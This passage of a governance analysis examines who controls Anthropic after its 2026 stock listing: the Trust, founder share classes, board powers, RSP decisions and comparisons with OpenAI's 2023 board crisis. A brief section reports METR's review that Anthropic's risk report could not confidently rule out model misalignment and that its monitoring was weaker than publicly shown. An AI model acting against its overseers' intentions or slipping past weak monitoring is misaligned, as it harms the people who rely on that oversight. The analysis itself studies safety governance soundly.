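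In August 2025 Anthropic also created the National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. Its first members included former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester, former acting defense secretary Patrick Shanahan, and former CIA deputy director David Cohen. They advise the company on working with the US government and its allies, including on uses of Claude in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research. Anthropic may listen to them closely, especially when a government agency is the customer. But they have no vote on company decisions, do not elect directors and have no role under the RSP, and management can ignore their advice without breaking any rule.

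### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organizations access to find and fix flaws in their own software. Trustees reportedly encouraged the restriction. They often attend board meetings and advise on safety and policy, according to a person familiar with the matter, so they could have argued for it directly to the directors.

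The RSP did not clearly require the restriction. None of the four capability thresholds in its current version concerns hacking, and the Trust could not yet require an outside review. The trustees apparently influenced the decision without using any formal power. It is not publicly known whether the directors voted on the restriction, discussed it or were simply told about it. It is also unclear whether Amodei needed persuading, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if the trustees or directors wanted a restriction and he did not.

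### The August risk report

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that there was a low risk, as of July, of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions. That judgment did not need a comparison with rivals, because it was about the risk itself. Unless marginal risk played a major role elsewhere in the report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve it without the board.

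METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

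The RSP entitled the directors to the underlying report, so they should have been able to see the same examples. How they judged those examples is not public. They could not have had METR's finished review when the report came out, because METR published it at least seven weeks later. Anthropic hopes eventually to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust look at a report, but version 3.4 does not require this. The order matters a lot for directors without a technical background, because an expert critique gives them specific questions to put to management. Without one, they mostly have management's account of its own work.

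In November METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up likely came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In a separate review, METR found that the August report had understated the acceleration.

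On November 10 Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the RSP's threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. When a Risk Report covers models past that threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review if the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The board can now decide for itself whether an omission is that important, even if the chief executive disagrees. It is unclear whether the directors helped decide that the company had passed the threshold, or asked management why the August report was too low. They had a personal reason to check the November statement, because US securities law can make directors liable for false statements in a company's registration documents.

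### The delay announced on November 30

Eleven days after the listing, Dario Amodei announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse. Amodei said the training delay was for security and alignment reasons and that no incident had prompted it. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) covered the announcement the same day.

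It was something of a surprise, because a month earlier Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay is evidence that Anthropic's management will accept some commercial cost for the sake of caution. It is much weaker evidence about the board, because under the RSP Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer could decide on both measures themselves. The chief executive of a newly listed company would normally discuss something this costly with his directors first, and Amodei may have done so, but it is unclear whether they voted.

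It is also unclear who will decide that the filters are good enough for releases to resume. In October, Sharma had advised boards to settle in advance who can impose a pause, what has to change before it ends, and who can override it. He also suggested that before every launch the finance chief work out the cost of a 90-day delay, including computing bills and promises to customers. If the filters took much longer than six weeks, the directors might have to choose between the pause and the company's revenue targets, but the RSP would not require Amodei to leave that choice to them.

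## The stock-market listing of 2026 and who can overrule the board

Anthropic sent regulators a confidential draft of its listing papers on June 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). It filed publicly on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19. When the offering closed the next day, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, Anthropic (2026) announced.

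Those investors got very little say over the board. In September, while the papers were still confidential, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* broke the news that the company was asking existing shareholders to approve a special class of stock for its founders. Anthropic now has five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Economic rights | Votes |
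|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | Yes | One a share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mostly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| F | The founders' company, the Founder LLC (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
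| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on a few listed matters |

The general vote covers ordinary shareholder resolutions and the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. One of those three is Yasmin Razavi. Before the listing, investors with voting preferred stock, voting as a class, elected her to the only seat reserved for Anthropic's private backers. The general vote now fills that seat, so the founders can keep or replace her at the next election.

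Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the stock, all of it Class N, according to the percentages Zinner takes from the final prospectus. Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale alongside the offering. Class N stock generally turns into Class A, and gains a vote, when its holder sells it to an unconnected buyer. This doesn't reduce the founders' voting power, because the Class A votes add up to 49.9% however many Class A shares there are.

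According to Zinner, the final prospectus also requires an additional approval for one of the four seats that give the Trust its majority. If that approval must come from the founders or the directors they elect, the Trust can freely fill only three of the seven seats. Anthropic wrote on the cover of the October version that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors.

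### The founders' share

According to the newsletter Popular AI (*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026), the Amodei siblings formed the Founder LLC with Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. Ben Mann, who has also used the title of co-founder, is not among them. Anthropic told Dina that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

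Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. If they held only ordinary shares, they would have lost most of their votes by doing so. Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in how the Class F share votes. Issuing new stock does not dilute the Class F share's voting power either.

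Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The phrase comes from a draft seen by Reuters, whose story Ya Libnan carried as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). The claim is about seven particular people, which fits with the share lapsing when most of them go. But the board supervises the work of several of the seven as managers, and two of the seven sit on the board.

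Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed them by 2.4 points. Founders whose companies already look likely to succeed are in a stronger position to demand control, so the figures don't show that founder control makes companies do better.

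How much the Class F share matters depends on whether the founders agree and how many of them are left.

If a pension fund proposed a resolution asking the board to limit how long it will hold back a finished model, the founders could defeat it by voting their LLC's share against it, even if every public shareholder voted for it. The resolution would fail by at least 50.1% to 49.9%, and by more if the founders also voted their own Class A stock, about 240 million shares each. Anthropic warned buyers in the prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. Most shareholder resolutions in the United States are advisory, so this lack of power matters more in board elections, where public shareholders could not remove Dario Amodei even if they blamed him for a terrible year.

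If the founders disagree, a majority of those still in the LLC decides how it votes. When all seven members vote on a yes-or-no question, there is always a majority. But if one founder has left and the other six split three to three over re-electing a director, the Class F share follows the Class A vote in proportion. If Class A holders vote 70% for the director and 30% against, the founders' 50.1% divides the same way and the director wins 70 to 30. Public shareholders then decide the election, although the founders' own Class A shares presumably count in the Class A vote.

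Founders will also leave over time. The Class F share goes away once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, each departure leaves fewer people controlling its votes. When three members are left, two of them together control 50.1% of the general vote, and those two could be the Amodei siblings.

After the share lapses, Class A holders alone elect the three directors. KSL reported from the prospectus that the board also divides into three groups of similar size, with members serving three-year terms. Suppose an investment firm then buys most of the Class A stock because it finds Anthropic too cautious. If each group contains one of the three seats, the firm will need three annual elections to win them all, and it will still face four directors from the Trust.

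Companies once used staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers. Large American companies have mostly given them up this century, since directors who face election every year pay more attention to shareholders. At Anthropic, the Trust already keeps a buyer from winning a majority of the board, so staggered terms would matter most if the Trust were gone. Anthropic declined to comment on the plan. Mowshowitz concluded that the Trust will run the company once enough founders leave. The Trust would then choose the board, but Anthropic states in the prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI.

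### A controlled company

Nasdaq considers a company "controlled" when one holder or group has more than half of the votes for electing directors. A controlled company doesn't need a majority of independent directors, or independent committees to nominate directors and set executives' pay. It still needs an independent audit committee. According to KSL, Anthropic is a controlled company because of the Trust's power over the board. Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

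She therefore chairs the board, serves as president under her brother, and helps pick candidates for the board that supervises them both. According to Zinner, the trustees must also notify her committee before they appoint a new trustee. The notice gives management time to object or suggest someone else, but it does not give the committee a veto.

Reed Hastings is the lead independent director. When an executive chairs a board, the person in this role usually runs the independent directors' private meetings and helps set the agenda. Hastings is a sensible choice because the Trust elected him, so the founders cannot vote him out. But the role does not normally carry an extra vote, and he would need other directors' support to overrule the Amodeis.

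Exchanges can relax these rules partly because a controlling owner usually has a lot of money in the company and watches its managers closely. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and have other jobs. The founders have large stakes, but several of them also manage the company.

### Changing or removing the Trust

The founders cannot use their share to remove a director whom the Trust elected. They would have to change the Trust itself, and it is much harder to tell whether they can.

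Under the charter in force before the listing, loops found, converting the Class T stock into ordinary stock needed the Trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. From this, loops inferred that any way of removing the Trust against its will must be in its unpublished trust agreement. Delaware law supports the inference, because a charter amendment that harms one class's special rights normally needs that class's approval, and the Trust holds all of Class T.

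Anthropic had described the stockholders' power to change the Trust without the trustees' consent as a safeguard in case the experimental design went wrong. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman argued that it might leave the Trust powerless. If the voting threshold was low, the founders and a few friendly investors could remove the trustees after the first decision they disliked, and trustees who knew this might avoid making such decisions.

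One press report put the threshold at 85% of the voting power. If that was correct, holders of slightly more than 15% of the votes could have saved the Trust, and Stein-Perlman's worst case was unlikely. The same rule would still offer real protection if it applied to the general vote today, because the founders, who hold 50.1%, would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A vote.

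Mowshowitz instead concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can now overrule the Trust together, without any outside shareholder. The employees' votes would come from Class E stock, which has a vote on "certain limited matters", according to the cover of the prospectus. That wording is compatible with his reading but does not confirm it. Popular AI describes the matters as specified protections. A month before the public filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described employees as tie-breakers on some corporate issues, which also fits his reading. None of these sources establishes how many employees would have to agree. Stokel-Walker found that changing the structure would take substantial agreement among a variety of parties, which sounds harder to get than agreement between the founders and employees alone.

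If Mowshowitz is right, the Trust's survival depends on Anthropic's staff. In some disputes, they might protect it better than investors would. If the Trust's directors had blocked a model that many researchers also thought was dangerous, those researchers would have good reason to vote to keep the Trust. But if the directors had dismissed a popular chief executive, or a long delay had halved the value of everyone's stock, the Trust could easily lose. Employees would also be voting on a proposal from the people who run their company.

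Anthropic answers that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL reported that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose even if someone not bound by its mission acquired the Class T stock. Those provisions are a weak substitute for the Trust, because the duty to balance interests is hard to enforce in court.

A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Elon Musk's xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025. In Delaware, the board must approve such a change first, and then it needs a majority of the shareholder vote, unless the charter requires more. Anthropic's founders could supply an ordinary shareholder majority alone, but they would also need the board's approval, which four Trust-elected directors could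 block.

### OpenAI's board and its reversal

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and employees and investors had no right to overrule them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Within four days Altman was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

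An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how staff would react if a board stopped a dangerous model. But it shows that a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive may be of little use if nearly everyone would leave with him.

The same thing could happen at Anthropic. If the Trust filled its vacant seat, its four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as CEO by four votes to three. He would remain a director, because the founders' share elects him. Thousands of employees could threaten to follow him to a new company or a competitor, and no class of stock would prevent that.

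The trustees would then come under pressure too. OpenAI's directors had to agree to their own replacement, whereas Anthropic's trustees could remove the directors and elect others willing to bring Amodei back. The trustees own no stock and do not work for the company, so they have less to lose by refusing to do this. But if most of its researchers left, the company could do little to advance the Trust's purpose.

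Investors would probably have less influence than Microsoft had in 2023. Anthropic estimates that it will keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale, according to Zinner, and about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 30. It could therefore go some time without asking its backers for more money. A collapsing share price would still put pressure on the board, partly by making employees poorer.

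On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's founders and staff could overrule the Trust by a vote and then restore Amodei through new directors, and might not need to threaten anyone. That would make his dismissal easier to reverse than the one at OpenAI, as long as the founders stayed united. If four of the seven founders thought the dismissal was justified, the LLC would not vote to overrule the Trust, and far fewer employees might want to leave.

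In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of it. A memorandum with California's attorney general confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors, whereas Anthropic's Trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven. The memorandum also explicitly authorizes the foundation's Safety and Security Committee to halt a model's release even if it meets the company's safety thresholds.

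On paper this is stronger than Anthropic's arrangement, but the people who hold the power are less independent of the business. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also gets richer as the company grows, while Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake. OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

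Ordinary release decisions look similar at the two companies. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee has to step in if it disagrees. Its authority to do so is clearer than any Anthropic's directors have, but the committee might still hesitate to use it if it expected another staff revolt.

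### When the guardians are wrong

"Ben & Jerry's risk" is the danger that people who protect a mission can also damage it, especially if nobody can remove them. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it left the social mission to an independent board whose members mostly choose their own successors. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. The next year, Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, and the independent board sued Unilever. People still disagree about which side served Ben & Jerry's better.

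Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors. Suppose they decided that the company should stop developing frontier models, and elected four directors who agreed. They might be right, but they might also drive its most careful researchers to less careful competitors, and Anthropic would lose its chance to influence the rest of the industry. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law school program director, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

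Anthropic's structure limits that risk by giving the trustees short terms and no power to manage the company themselves. Stockholders can also change the Trust, which is the most direct protection against bad trustees, but they could use this power just as easily against good ones. Founders and employees could vote to remove trustees who had wrecked a sound company, or trustees who had correctly tried to stop a release that everyone else wanted.
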